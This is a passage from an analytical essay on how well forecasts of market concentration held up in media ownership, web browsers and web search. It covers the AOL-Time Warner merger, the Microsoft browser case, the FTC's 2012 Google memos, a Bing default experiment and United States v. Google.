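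The theory also doesn't specify how long the cycle lasts, so a forecaster who sees concentration falling can infer that it may rise again, but not whether that will take three years or twenty. And unless the forecaster measures the two forces beforehand, one of the four combinations will fit almost any history afterwards.

Noam used this mechanism to forecast a hierarchy in which a few "integrator" companies would control distribution and many small companies would supply them with specialised content. Strong economies of scale and high barriers to entry would protect the integrators, while starting a content company would be cheap. He expected antitrust law alone to be too weak to change the structure at the top.

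### AOL and Time Warner

The merger of AOL and Time Warner was a forecast backed by shareholders' money. AOL was the largest internet provider in the United States, and InternetNews' *FCC Gives AOL Time Warner A-OK* put its subscribers at nearly 29 million worldwide. Those subscribers connected over ordinary telephone lines, while cable companies had begun to sell much faster connections that AOL could not get access to on terms it liked. Time Warner owned the country's second-largest cable network, along with film, television, music and magazine businesses. The two companies announced the deal, then the largest merger in history, in January 2000.

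Supporters and opponents of the AOL-Time Warner merger both expected the combined company to be powerful. Hits Daily Double's *AOL-TW OK'd by FCC* reported that FCC chairman William Kennard called the merger "Convergence Illustrated" on the day the agency approved it in January 2001. Consumer groups feared it would harm competition in high-speed internet access, instant messaging and interactive television, according to International Information Programs' *Fact Sheet* (2001).

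The FCC's main worry about instant messaging was that AOL blocked competitors' attempts to connect to its service. AOL's users could see which of their friends were online and exchange short texts with them, but they could not reach people on rival services. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2001) argues that network effects draw new users to the largest service. If that service also refuses to connect with the others, its own users lose little, since most of their friends are already there, but users of the small services lose a great deal. They therefore move to the large one, and the gap widens until the market "tips" into near-monopoly. In a footnote, the FCC suggested measuring a company's strength by the square of its market share. The number of possible pairs of users grows that way, so a service three times the size of its rival would be nine times as strong.

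AOL answered that millions of people already used several messaging services at once. The FCC replied that using several services was a nuisance and no substitute for connecting them, since each user had to keep several names, passwords and friend lists. It also saw no evidence of any new technology good enough to overtake AOL.

The resulting condition applied only to advanced messaging with streaming video over AOL Time Warner's cable lines. The company could not offer this service until it had connected with competitors, either through an industry standard or through contracts with three of them. It could also ask for release if it proved that circumstances had changed. Commissioner Michael Powell objected that the agency was regulating a product that "does not as yet exist", according to InternetNews' *FCC to Lift AOL Video IM Ban*, published two years later.

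By then Powell was chairman and AOL Time Warner was asking to be released from the condition. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) reports that AOL's share of messaging fell from 100% in June 1999 to 75.3% in March 2000, 61.5% that December and 58.5% in February 2003. Microsoft and Yahoo had both launched rival services in the summer of 1999, and by the winter of 2002–03 they averaged 22.2% and 19.3%. In a tipping market the leader should gain share as the market grows, but AOL had lost it. The FCC removed the condition on 31 July 2003.

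Commissioners Copps and Adelstein dissented, noting that AOL's share had hardly moved since 2001 and that AOL still had more users than all its rivals combined. Taken at face value, the shares for that winter give an HHI of about 4,300, so the market was highly concentrated, as the dissenters said. But it was not tipping toward a single provider.

The majority had also changed its mind about people who used several messaging services. The FCC treated them in 2001 as victims of AOL's refusal to connect, and in 2003 as evidence that nobody was locked in. BellSouth, the telephone company, complained that these people inflated the rivals' figures. A survey had found that 20% of AOL's messaging users also had another service, and the shares counted them twice.

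The 2001 condition probably does not explain why the forecast failed. It never covered ordinary text messaging, and most of AOL's decline came before the FCC imposed it. The network effects were real, but the messaging programs were free and a computer could run three of them at once. People later moved their conversations to social networks and phones, and AOL closed its messenger in December 2017. The larger merger had ended in 2009, when Time Warner spun off AOL.

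### Bagdikian's five companies in 2026

Two of the five companies on the 2004 list are now one company. On 6 October 2026 Paramount, Viacom's successor, bought Warner Bros. Discovery, Time Warner's successor. The deal was worth $110 billion and created a company called Skydance (Fischer, 2026, *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance*). Paramount had to outbid Netflix and overcome a legal challenge from 12 state attorneys general (Manfredi, 2026, *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes*). Skydance owns two major film studios, CBS, HBO and CNN.

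News Corporation split in 2013 into a newspaper company and a television company, both now led by Lachlan Murdoch. Disney bought most of the Murdochs' film and television studios in 2019. Bertelsmann still owns Penguin Random House, the largest American book publisher. Comcast now owns NBC, which belonged to General Electric when Bagdikian thought it might become a sixth giant. In January 2026, Comcast moved many of its cable channels into a separate company, Versant.

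People still cite counts like Bagdikian's. *How US media consolidation endangers press freedom* (Committee to Protect Journalists, 2026) says that 50 companies owned 90% of American media companies in 1983, though Bagdikian had written "more than half". It also says that six corporations now control almost all media: Comcast, Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Sony and Amazon. Google is not among the six, although its YouTube service has the largest share of US television viewing. That share reached a record 15.8% in August 2026, about twice Netflix's (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge*).

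Television viewing is much less concentrated than it was when Bagdikian started. According to Noam's *Media Concentration in the United States*, the three broadcast networks together had 92% of viewing in the early 1980s, which implies an HHI of at least 2,800. In May 2026, YouTube ranked first among media companies with 13.8% (Nielsen, 2026). Figures published in June by MediaPost's *Nielsen* (2026) gave Disney 10.3%, and put Fox third with 9.9% if its proposed purchase of Roku, a streaming company, is completed. On that basis the three had about 34%. Even if a fourth company had matched Fox, the total would have been under 44%, so at least five companies were needed to reach half of all viewing. On Bagdikian's 1987 list, three companies were enough, though he counted business rather than viewing time. The October merger may have reduced the number needed today to four.

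The result is similar for online news. Scialla tallied visits to the 50 most popular American news sites for the year to November 2025 and found that seven owners received more than half of the 45.6 billion visits. The New York Times and the Murdoch family's sites each had about 12%, with the Times slightly ahead. Concentration by owner is still low, with an HHI below 700, because most of the seven have small shares and the rest of the traffic is widely spread.

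The leaders in online advertising are much larger. For 2024, Google reported about $265 billion in worldwide advertising revenue, Meta about $161 billion and Amazon about $56 billion. None of the three appeared on the 2004 list, and none became large in advertising by buying newspapers or television networks.

These companies closely resemble the integrators in Noam's hierarchy. YouTube distributes video made by millions of people and small companies, and spends mostly on computers, software and advertising systems. A rival to YouTube would be extremely expensive to start, even though starting a channel costs almost nothing. Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN, fourth and sixth among Scialla's news owners, mostly republish other companies' stories.

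The fit is weaker in television, where several large companies still both make and distribute programmes and the leading integrator has less than a sixth of viewing. Noam's forecast had no date or company names, and by 2013 Google and Facebook were already big. It deserves more credit for predicting that concentration would settle in distribution than for foresight about who would control it. Bagdikian, Lessig and most of their critics had looked mainly at the companies that owned studios, stations and publishing houses.

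## Web browsers: forecasts from Netscape to Chrome

Forecasts about web browsers are easier to check than Bagdikian's because many were made in a court case, with percentages and dates. The federal government and twenty states sued Microsoft in May 1998, and the trial ran from October 1998 to June 1999. The government's economists and the judge expected Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, to win most of the market, and it did. By one widely used count, it kept its majority until 2010. Google, whose Chrome browser eventually replaced it as the leader, was founded six weeks before the trial opened.

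### The browser as a threat to Windows

Netscape, a start-up, released its Navigator browser in December 1994. According to *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026), three-quarters of internet users had adopted it within four months. People wanted Navigator for reading web pages, but Microsoft worried that it might become more than a browser.

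Programs use an operating system's interfaces, called APIs, to do things like print a document or save a file. A program written for the Windows APIs does not run on a Macintosh without extra work. Developers wrote for Windows because most computer users had it, and people bought Windows because it had the most programs. This network effect, which the trial court called the applications barrier to entry, protected Microsoft from new operating systems. Navigator ran on Windows, the Macintosh and other systems. If it eventually offered enough APIs of its own, developers could write for Navigator instead, and their customers could use whichever operating system they liked.

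Netscape also distributed Java, a system from Sun Microsystems meant to run the same program on any computer. Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee (2005), in *U.S. v. Microsoft*, quote Netscape's technology chief boasting that Navigator and Java would reduce Windows to "slightly buggy device drivers", the software that connects a computer to its printer or screen. The three economists, who worked for Microsoft on the case, point out that Navigator offered few APIs at the time and had no robust programming language, so the boast was a forecast about a product that did not yet exist. Bill Gates still took it seriously, and warned his staff in May 1995 that Netscape had 70% of browser use and could decide which extensions to the web caught on.

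### What Microsoft did about it

Microsoft put Internet Explorer into Windows 95 in August 1995 and charged nothing for it. Netscape had given away trial versions but charged for the finished product, and it needed the money to pay its developers. "Our business model works even if all Internet software is free," Gates said, explaining that Microsoft was still selling operating systems. Microsoft told the court that it spent about $100 million a year developing the browser.

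Microsoft also used contracts to control how browsers reached people. *Testimony of Franklin M. Fisher* (Fisher, 1998) describes these contracts. Fisher, an MIT economist, was the government's main expert witness. Computer makers that wanted Windows had to take Internet Explorer and could not remove it. By August 1996, about 2,500 internet providers had signed agreements that usually made Internet Explorer their preferred browser in return for free software. Microsoft offered the largest providers a place in Windows itself, where new customers could sign up. In return, a typical contract required at least 75% of the provider's software shipments to carry Internet Explorer and no other browser.

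Microsoft's most important distribution deal was with AOL. Microsoft gave AOL a place on the Windows desktop, and in exchange AOL made Internet Explorer its default browser. AOL competed with Microsoft's own online service, MSN, and Gates accepted that giving it this place was like "putting a bullet through MSN's head". By January 1998 Microsoft estimated that 92% of AOL's users had Internet Explorer.

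These deals mattered because few people went looking for a browser. Downloading one over a typical modem could take two hours and often failed. In March 1997 Kumar Mehta, who tracked browser use at Microsoft, reported that almost 60% of web users had never downloaded any software, and that 80% of those without Internet Explorer had no plans to switch to it. He concluded that if Microsoft took Internet Explorer out of Windows, most Navigator users would never switch. This reluctance to change browsers helped Netscape keep its existing users, but it would also help Microsoft keep the new users it reached first.

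### The forecasts at trial

In his November 1999 findings of fact, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson explained how to predict a browser's share of all use from its share of new use (US Department of Justice, 2006). A browser with 50% of all use but only 30% of new use will drift towards 30% overall as the market grows and people replace their computers. By February 1998, Microsoft's data showed 62% of new internet connections using Internet Explorer and 38% using Navigator. Internet Explorer's overall share was still only about 45%, but it would approach 62% even if its share of new connections stopped growing.

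Microsoft's own forecasters used the same logic. Mehta tried different assumptions, and the forecast for three years out stayed above 60%, "barring something radically different happening in the market", according to an email in the Department of Justice's proposed findings. AOL agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998, and its directors had a similar estimate when they voted.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
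|---|---|---|
| Giga Information Group, a research firm Microsoft quoted to web publishers | Internet Explorer at 65% in 1998 and 75% in 1999 | Too high: about 50% in late 1998, and still below 70% in mid-2000 |
| Microsoft, February 1998 | Internet Explorer at 61% in June 2000 and 65% in June 2001 | Too low: just under 70% in June 2000 |
| Report to AOL's directors, 1998 | Navigator at 35% to 40% by late 2000 | Slightly high: about 30% in June 2000 |
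| Judge Jackson, November 1999 | Internet Explorer above 60% and Navigator below 40% by January 2001 | Correct, and true by June 2000 |

*An Analysis of the Government's Economic Case in U.S. v. Microsoft* (Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee, 2001) gives the figures for June 2000. The figures agree with the judge's forecast, which is good evidence for it because Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee were Microsoft's consultants and had no reason to favor him. His forecast was the easiest to make, though, because he was predicting only about a year ahead and Internet Explorer had already passed 50%.

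The speed of the change is also hard to see in the HHI. Navigator had about 80% of use in January 1996 and Internet Explorer about 5%, for an HHI of at least 6,400. The index was about 4,700 in August 1998, when the two were nearly level at 48% and 49%, and back up to 5,800 by June 2000, when they were at 30% and 70%. It moved by less than a third while the leader and the challenger swapped places.

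The economists disagreed far more about how long this would last. Fisher expected a self-reinforcing cycle in which developers would design websites for Internet Explorer because most people used it, and people would use it because websites worked best with it. Microsoft also controlled the main ways of distributing a rival browser. Unless someone checked Microsoft's conduct, he wrote, entry into browsers would very likely become "difficult or impossible". He did not say when this would end.

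Richard Schmalensee, the dean of MIT's business school, testified as Microsoft's economist that the software business had "exceedingly low barriers to entry" (Webster, 1999, *Summary of Written Testimony of Microsoft Witness Professor Richard L. Schmalensee*). He also testified that the Windows desktop was not a "particularly important channel of distribution". The Register (1999), a technology news site, found this odd because Microsoft's executives believed the opposite. Maitland reported that when Schmalensee returned to the stand in June 1999, he said both sides were still fighting the browser war and AOL's purchase had made Netscape a more serious threat. Evans, in *All the Facts That Fit*, put Navigator's share at about 40% of users late that year and calculated that it would pass 60% if AOL switched its subscribers to Navigator.

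AOL never did. It sued Microsoft and settled in 2003 in a deal that included a new licence to use Internet Explorer. It ended support for the Netscape browser in 2008. Schmalensee was right that barriers to entry were lower than Fisher thought, but wrong about where the challenge would come from.

In 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. It reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, because the government had not properly defined a browser market or proved that barriers to entry protected it. The government had strong evidence for its forecast of Microsoft's browser share, but thin evidence of the barriers needed to make that dominance last.

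### Distribution or a better product?

Judge Jackson thought Microsoft's browser had to become good enough before distribution could increase its share. He found that by late 1996 the average user could see little difference between Internet Explorer and Navigator. Internet Explorer's share then rose quickly, months before version 4.0 began to beat Navigator in many reviews, so he inferred that superior quality could not have caused the rise. Evans replied that version 3.0 was already at least Navigator's equal and version 4.0 plainly better, so computer makers had less reason to pay for a second browser.

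Fisher made a sharper comparison by tracking Internet Explorer's share among customers of different internet providers, using a record of advertisements loaded on web pages, sampled one day a month.

| Customers of | January 1997 | August 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers known to treat both browsers equally | 20% | just under 30% |
| All providers | 20% | 49% |
| AOL and CompuServe, which had restrictive contracts | just over 20% | over 87% |

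All three groups had access to the same improving versions of Internet Explorer, yet it gained almost seven times as much at AOL and CompuServe as at the neutral providers. The comparison is not an experiment, since providers chose which contracts to sign and AOL's customers may have been less likely to change a default. But these differences are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap. The comparison also understates the effect of distribution, because many of the neutral providers' customers received Internet Explorer with a new computer.

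Timothy Bresnahan of Stanford and Pai-Ling Yin of Harvard Business School studied that other channel, the distribution of browsers on new computers. *Standard Setting in Markets* (2004) examines why a market with network effects abandoned the browser that first looked likely to become its standard. A companion study, *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choice*, analyzes how quickly people took up each new version of a browser and, separately, what determined the shares of competing brands. Both analyses compare the effect of distribution on new computers with that of technical progress, measured by the release of newer and better versions.

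Distribution had the larger effect in both. In an interview reposted as *Channels vs. Superior Product* (2006), Yin called distribution twice as important as technical progress. According to a Chicago Fed conference summary, new versions spread mainly because people bought new computers, and less because the browsers improved. The factor of two is less certain than the ranking because a count of releases is a rough measure of quality, since one release may fix a few faults and another may transform the product. Fisher's figures, which come from a different channel, agree with the ranking.

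This result also affects how long we should expect a lead to last. If people used Internet Explorer because it came with the computer rather than for its quality, Microsoft could keep its lead without staying ahead technically, for as long as new computers remained the main way people got browsers.

### How Internet Explorer lost its lead

Internet Explorer's share peaked above 90% in the early 2000s. Microsoft released version 6 in 2001 but did not release version 7 until 2006. Mozilla, a non-profit that grew out of Netscape's 1998 decision to publish its code, released Firefox in 2004, and Google released Chrome in 2008. Internet Explorer fell below half of worldwide use in 2010 and Chrome overtook it around 2012, according to StatCounter, which counts page views. Net Applications, which counted visitors and weighted them by country, did not show Chrome ahead until 2016.

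On either count, Internet Explorer held a majority for more than ten years. Its dominance was durable if the test is the move from dial-up to broadband, which it survived, but not by the stricter test of the later move to smartphones, where it had almost no presence. Even so, a forecaster who called it a lasting monopoly in 1999 would have looked right for a decade.

Broadband removed one of the barriers that Fisher had described. A file that took two hours to download over a 28.8-kilobit modem took under three minutes at 1.5 megabits a second, so a user who disliked the browser on a new computer could replace it within minutes. The barrier was real in 1998, but it depended on slow telephone lines, and it was already clear that lines were getting faster.

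The case may also have helped the newcomers. The final settlement let computer makers remove visible access to Internet Explorer, and Evans and his co-authors wrote that the "near-death experience" had made Microsoft more careful. Fisher had warned about what would happen if nobody checked Microsoft's conduct, but the courts partly checked it. We can't know what would have happened otherwise, so his long-run forecast can't be called simply wrong.

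### Chrome and the code that everyone shares

Google built the first version of Chrome from WebKit, the openly licensed engine Apple had developed for Safari, and V8, a new engine of its own that ran the code in web pages. Chrome also kept malicious web pages away from the rest of the computer, using security technology from a company Google had bought. Chan and colleagues attribute Chrome's rise to its speed and its suitability for modern web applications.

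Speed alone would not have made Chrome known to hundreds of millions of people, but Google also advertised it on its home page. By 2024, Google owned the two most visited websites in the world, its search page and YouTube. Munir, Kollnig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* that Google's strengths in websites, browsers and advertising reinforce one another. Chrome came to Android, Google's phone operating system, in 2012. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for requiring phone makers to install Chrome if they wanted Google's app store. Microsoft had used Windows in much the same way, and a forecaster who knew Bresnahan and Yin's result would have expected the tactic to work again.

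Munir and colleagues put Chrome's share at more than 63%, and in July 2026 Chan and colleagues still called it the dominant browser on personal computers. It has had a majority for only about ten years, since the mid-2010s, but unlike Internet Explorer it made the move to phones. In September 2025 a federal judge refused to order Google to sell Chrome.

Chrome's dominance is unusual because anyone can copy and alter most of its code, which Google publishes as Chromium, much as developers can download and adapt open-weight AI models. In 2013 Google stopped sharing the WebKit browser engine with Apple and started its own version, Blink, complaining that the other partners were "slowing everybody down". Opera moved to Google's code that year, and in 2020 Microsoft rebuilt Edge, its successor to Internet Explorer, on Chromium. Among the major browsers, only Safari and Firefox still run on engines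 independent of Google's.

Adopting Chromium saves a company the cost of developing an engine, and websites designed for Chrome should work in its browser. The Department of Justice had listed that cost as a barrier to entry in its proposed findings, and Schmalensee could reasonably have expected a much less concentrated market once it almost disappeared. Starting a browser did become cheap, but Chrome kept most of the users because copying its engine does not give a rival a home page, a phone operating system or an app store. Google also employs most of the engineers who write Chromium, and a rival that wants to depart from Google's choices has to maintain its own changes whenever the shared code changes.

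Netscape's original boast came partly true. On desktop computers, people now do much of their work, messaging and viewing inside a browser, as Netscape hoped. But Windows still runs most personal computers, and the browser that took over much of its role is Chrome, which Google could subsidise from advertising.

### Browsers with AI built in

Two AI companies released browsers in 2025: Perplexity launched Comet in July, and OpenAI launched Atlas in October. Both include an assistant that can read a page and carry out tasks on it, such as filling in a form. Both browsers use Chromium, so their success would reduce Chrome's share of users but not the industry's dependence on Google's code. Google has put its Gemini models into Chrome, and Microsoft has added its Copilot assistant to Edge, which gives people a reason to stay with the browser they already have.

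The newcomers had not displaced Chrome by the summer of 2026. They also have to pay for the computing power and electricity used by every request to an AI assistant, whereas Netscape could make another copy of Navigator for almost nothing. Chan and colleagues think this favours companies with other profitable businesses or their own chips and data centres. Google can afford to give away an AI service despite these costs, as Microsoft could afford to give away its browser in 1995.

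## Web search: forecasts before and after Google's rise

The government's case against Microsoft prompted Sheu and Carley (2001) to ask, in *Monopoly Power on the Web*, whether search engines were also heading toward monopoly. Using data from 2000, they expected a few engines to dominate, with Yahoo the most likely leader. The market did concentrate, but the dominant company was Google, which ranked outside the top eleven in their data.

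### Nineteen search engines in 2000

Searching was free and few search companies published their advertising sales, so Sheu and Carley could not measure shares of revenue. They instead used audience reach, the percentage of web users who visited a site at least once in a month. The ratings service Nielsen//NetRatings estimated it from a panel of about 43,000 people browsing at home. In June 2000 Yahoo reached 47% of them, Microsoft's MSN 36%, Disney's Go 19% and Netscape's site 15%. The figures for all 19 engines added up to about 200%, because people visited several sites. Sheu and Carley divided each figure by that total, which gave Yahoo a market share of about 23%.

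On these shares the CR4 was 58% and the HHI averaged 1,163 over the year to June 2000, which made the market moderately concentrated under the merger guidelines of the time. Sheu and Carley suspected that this overstated concentration, because many engines linked to rivals on their results pages. They built a second index that added to each engine's reach 70% of the reach of every engine linking to it, assuming that the two engines already shared the other 30% of visitors. An engine with a reach of 5% and a link from Yahoo, which had a reach of 47%, would get credit for 5 + 0.7 × 47, or about 38%. Small engines gained the most, and the index came out at 870, which counted as unconcentrated.

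Sheu and Carley still expected the search market to concentrate. Yahoo and MSN were gaining reach while most other engines lost it, and older engines tended to have larger audiences. The leaders also offered email and chat, which made them harder to leave. The web had doubled to two billion pages in the six months to June 2000, and a newcomer would have to index all of it at once, while existing engines only had to keep up with its growth. If only a few engines survived, they thought Yahoo was the most likely to be among them, with MSN and Netscape as other possibilities.

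By 2023 Google had 92% of web search worldwide, according to the measurement firm StatCounter, cited in *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), which outlines an experiment on search defaults. That share alone implies an HHI of at least 8,464.

### Why the data could not show Google coming

Reach counts a person who visits a site once a month the same as a person who visits every hour. Portals such as Yahoo, MSN and Netscape offered news, email and shopping as well as search. Suppose that in one month 50 people each open a portal once to check the weather, while 10 people each use a search engine 40 times. The portal's reach is five times as high, but the search engine gets 400 visits and the portal only 50.

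Yahoo's figure also included people who saw Google's results. Yahoo's editors compiled a directory of websites by hand, and when a search found no match there, Yahoo showed results from Google. Sheu and Carley mentioned this in a note, but their data counted these visitors as Yahoo's alone. Any number of people could therefore come to depend on Google's results through Yahoo without increasing Google's reach in the data.

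The links between engines were no better a guide. Sheu and Carley recorded whether one site linked to another, but not how many people followed the link. Google scored well on some of their measures of network position, but so did AltaVista and Yahoo. Sheu and Carley wanted later audience figures to test whether well-connected engines went on to gain users.

Sheu and Carley's paper contained a better clue. Yahoo, the largest incumbent, had about 150 editors, who could not review a billion new pages every six months. Google and AltaVista used crawlers, programs that follow links and index pages automatically, and could cover more of the web by adding computers. Sheu and Carley treated the web's growth as a barrier that protected the incumbents, but it was making Yahoo's method obsolete. A forecaster who followed this clue could still easily have picked AltaVista. Choosing between Google and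 AltaVista required comparing the quality of their results, which Sheu and Carley left for future research. They also set no date, so we can score only the direction of their forecast and their choice of leaders.

### The FTC's memos of 2012

Eleven years later, economists at the Federal Trade Commission relied on a similar measure. The FTC had begun investigating in June 2011 how Google ranked its own services and the contracts that put its search engine on other companies' websites and phones. In August 2012 the agency's lawyers and economists sent the commissioners separate recommendations. Wolters Kluwer's *Revisiting FTC's 2013 Google Decision* reports that the agency accidentally released every other page of the lawyers' memo in 2015. A much fuller set of documents came out in March 2021 with Politico's *How Washington fumbled the future*.

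The economists, Christopher Adams and John Yun, recommended closing the case. By their figures, Google had 65% of clicks on search advertisements at the five largest engines, up from 55% in 2008. They thought this overstated its power, because about 80% of searchers used an engine other than Google in a given month. That 80% would have included someone who used Google a thousand times and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once. They pointed out that Microsoft and Yahoo together had held a steady 30% of searches for four years. But Yahoo had given up its own search technology and relied on Microsoft's, and Microsoft was losing about $2 billion a year on Bing, so the 30% depended on how long Microsoft was willing to bear those losses.

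Their worst errors concerned phones. They put phone searches at 8% of the total and gave them little weight. Politico reported that they expected people to keep searching mainly on computers, and that they saw Microsoft, Mozilla and Amazon as viable competitors to Google in phone software. By 2021 about 62% of searches took place on phones and tablets, and nearly all American smartphones ran either Google's Android or Apple's iOS.

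The lawyers had better information about phones because they used Google's internal documents, which showed that phones accounted for 9.5% of Google's searches in 2010 and 17.3% in 2011. Staff at Google and Microsoft expected phones to overtake computers. The lawyers urged the commissioners to sue over contracts that made Google the exclusive search provider on phones. The commissioners refused because they considered mobile search a small part of the market, according to *Records Show FTC Botched Google Antitrust Investigation* (2021), published by the privacy group EPIC.

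The lawyers also objected to contracts under which other websites showed Google's search box and advertisements. FTC staff (2012) wrote in their main memo that these contracts did only modest harm to the websites but denied Microsoft the scale it needed to compete and would keep out new entrants in the longer term.

The FTC staff were much less sure about the rest of the case. Lipscomb, a competition lawyer at Google, collected their doubts on the company's behalf in *The 2012 FTC staff papers* (2021). The staff had found the argument that competition was "one click away" compelling, and they did not recommend suing Google for favouring its own services in search results. All five commissioners voted to close the investigation in January 2013.

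### Android and the price of a default

Google bought Android in 2005 and licensed it to phone makers for free, earning money from searches on those phones. It also shared advertising revenue with Apple and the large American phone companies in return for placing its search engine on their devices. FTC lawyers calculated that Google was the default on 86% of devices. They quoted Andy Rubin, who ran Android, as saying that with a Verizon deal "we will own the US market".

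These deals extended Google's lead from computers to phones, a change that Microsoft's browser did not survive. Google's dominance therefore meets the test of durability, which is lasting ten years and through one major change of technology.

The economists had dismissed the default because changing it took "a few taps", which they called "trivial switching costs". Ken Heyer, a senior colleague, suggested that the FTC find out how much Google paid for the default, since Google would not pay much for something worth little. Nothing in the published memos shows that anyone did. Court records later put the payment to Apple at $1 billion for 2014, and by 2021 Google was spending about $26 billion a year on default positions across browsers and phones. Bidding against Microsoft may have pushed the price up, but neither company would have bid billions for a setting that users routinely changed.

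### Were both sides wrong?

Manne and Auer (2021), in *The FTC Did Not ‘Fumble the Future’ in Its Google Search Investigation*, defended the FTC's decision. They wrote that in antitrust investigations of fast-changing markets "false predictions are the norm", so officials should try to limit the damage a wrong prediction can do. The FTC's economists had doubted that Google's conduct harmed consumers and that any remedy would work, and Manne and Auer thought the economists' mistakes about phones did not change either judgement. They also defended Google's payments to be the default search engine, arguing that search companies were competing to be installed and that Apple could use the money to sell phones for less.

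Manne and Auer argued that the lawyers had also misjudged the future. The lawyers thought the difficulty of writing search algorithms kept newcomers out, yet DuckDuckGo and Bing had both entered. Nor had the lawyers foreseen that voice assistants would compete with Google. They had also claimed that 92% of Yelp's users came from Google, but that figure covered only visits through a web browser, and Yelp's own app accounted for 40% of its searches. Manne and Auer added that Airbnb, Booking.com and Zillow had all grown in specialised search despite Google's supposed power over such sites.

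The stronger points are that Yelp's figure was misleading and that the lawyers underestimated advertising outside search, including video. But Bing's entry shows only that a rich company could build a search engine and lose money on it. Voice assistants did not reduce Google's share of search. The specialised sites grew, but Google stayed ahead of them. *Market or Markets?* (2024), a study of people's browsing, found that participants began more than half of their search sessions with a Google product in 24 of 30 subject areas.

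The economists' mistake was also the more important one, because the commissioners had to decide whether contracts for phones mattered, and the lawyers had the trend right on that question. Manne and Auer make a stronger argument about what a lawsuit would have achieved. If people used Google because they preferred it, banning the contracts would have changed little, and the FTC had no good evidence either way.

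### Paying people to use Bing

Evidence came from Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. In March and April 2024 they recruited Americans who searched on a computer with Google or Bing, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covers 1,461 people, nearly all of them Google users at the start. The researchers assigned the Google users to groups at random:

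| Group | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people to pick a default and showed them how to set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Switch bonus | Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 58% switched, and 33% of those stayed with Bing |
| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and Bing had a 46% share among them after two months |

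A control group got instructions about browser bookmarks, and its use of search engines did not change. Smaller groups were offered other amounts to switch for two weeks. Offering $1 raised Bing's share to 31%, and offering $25 raised it only to 74%. Many people therefore cared very little which engine they used, while about a quarter would not give up Google even for $25.

The first two groups faced the same choice at the end, but people in the second had used Bing for two weeks. About 19% of everyone offered $10 chose Bing, compared with 1.2% of those who were only asked to choose. Of the people who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected. Google users had underrated Bing, and they had little reason to find out while Google was their default.

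Inattention explains part of the result in the third group. Among the people who kept using Bing, 38% said they wanted to, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or could not be bothered. The researchers estimate that about a third of users never reconsider their default.

They then calculated that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone paid attention, switched without effort and judged both engines accurately. Defaults and mistaken beliefs protect a large part of Google's lead, but Google would still have about three-quarters of the users without them. The economists were right in 2012 that most people preferred Google, but the default mattered more than they claimed.

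Small differences in quality seem to matter less. The extension secretly reversed the order of the results on every page for some Bing users. They rated Bing's results as worse, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a drop the researchers could not distinguish from chance. The true effect could be as large as nine points.

The experiment covered only computers, and slides that the Department of Justice used at trial in 2023 reported that defaults have a stronger effect on phones. Its participants take online surveys for money, so they may respond more to a $10 offer than other people would. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, part of the company that owns Bing, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

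### Choice screens and shared data

Europe had already tried something close to the active-choice treatment. After the European Commission's 2018 decision against Google over Android, the company had to show Android users there a list of search engines to choose from. Allcott and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo found small effects. In Allcott and colleagues' own model, a choice screen in Chrome on computers would similarly add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share.

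Manne and Auer had suggested that Europe's results were disappointing either because the remedies were too weak or because Google's position did not come from misconduct. The experiment suggests that people shown a list of search engines choose the one they already know, so a choice screen has little effect even if earlier contracts helped make Google familiar.

Changing the default has a much bigger effect. The researchers estimate that making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 points but leave users worse off by the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many who strongly preferred Google would never switch back. They prefer making Bing the default at first and showing a choice screen later, which they estimate would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

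Search data is the other common explanation for Google's lead. A search engine learns from what people click, so an engine with more users can improve its results and attract more users. The FTC's lawyers took this argument seriously in 2012. The economists replied that by December 2011 Microsoft was handling as many searches as Google had two years earlier, so it was hard to claim that Microsoft had too few to compete.

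Allcott and colleagues tested the idea on Bing's internal records. For searches that were new to Bing, they measured how often people clicked on a result as Bing gathered more data about each search. The click rate rose with the logarithm of the number of searches, so going from 1,000 searches to 2,000 raised it as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. At that rate, access to all of Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

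This result supports the economists' view that data alone did not put Microsoft out of contention. But it covers only click and search records, not other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more users. The researchers consider it more speculative than the rest of their findings.

### *United States v. Google*

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 over much the same default contracts that the FTC had declined to challenge. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. American law allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product, so the government had to show that Google had protected its position by other means. Mehta found that the default contracts did this by keeping rivals from reaching the users they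 needed to grow.

The remedy was much milder than the government wanted. Mehta's September 2025 ruling let Google keep Chrome and continue paying for defaults, though not for exclusive ones. The final judgment, issued on 5 December, limits default contracts to one year, requires Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, and sets up a technical committee to help with enforcement. The terms run for six years, and Google had until mid-2026 to comply with most of them, according to PPC Land, an advertising news site.

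If Allcott and colleagues are right, sharing data will have little effect on Google's market share. The one-year limit gives rivals more chances to bid for a default, but they still have to outbid Google.

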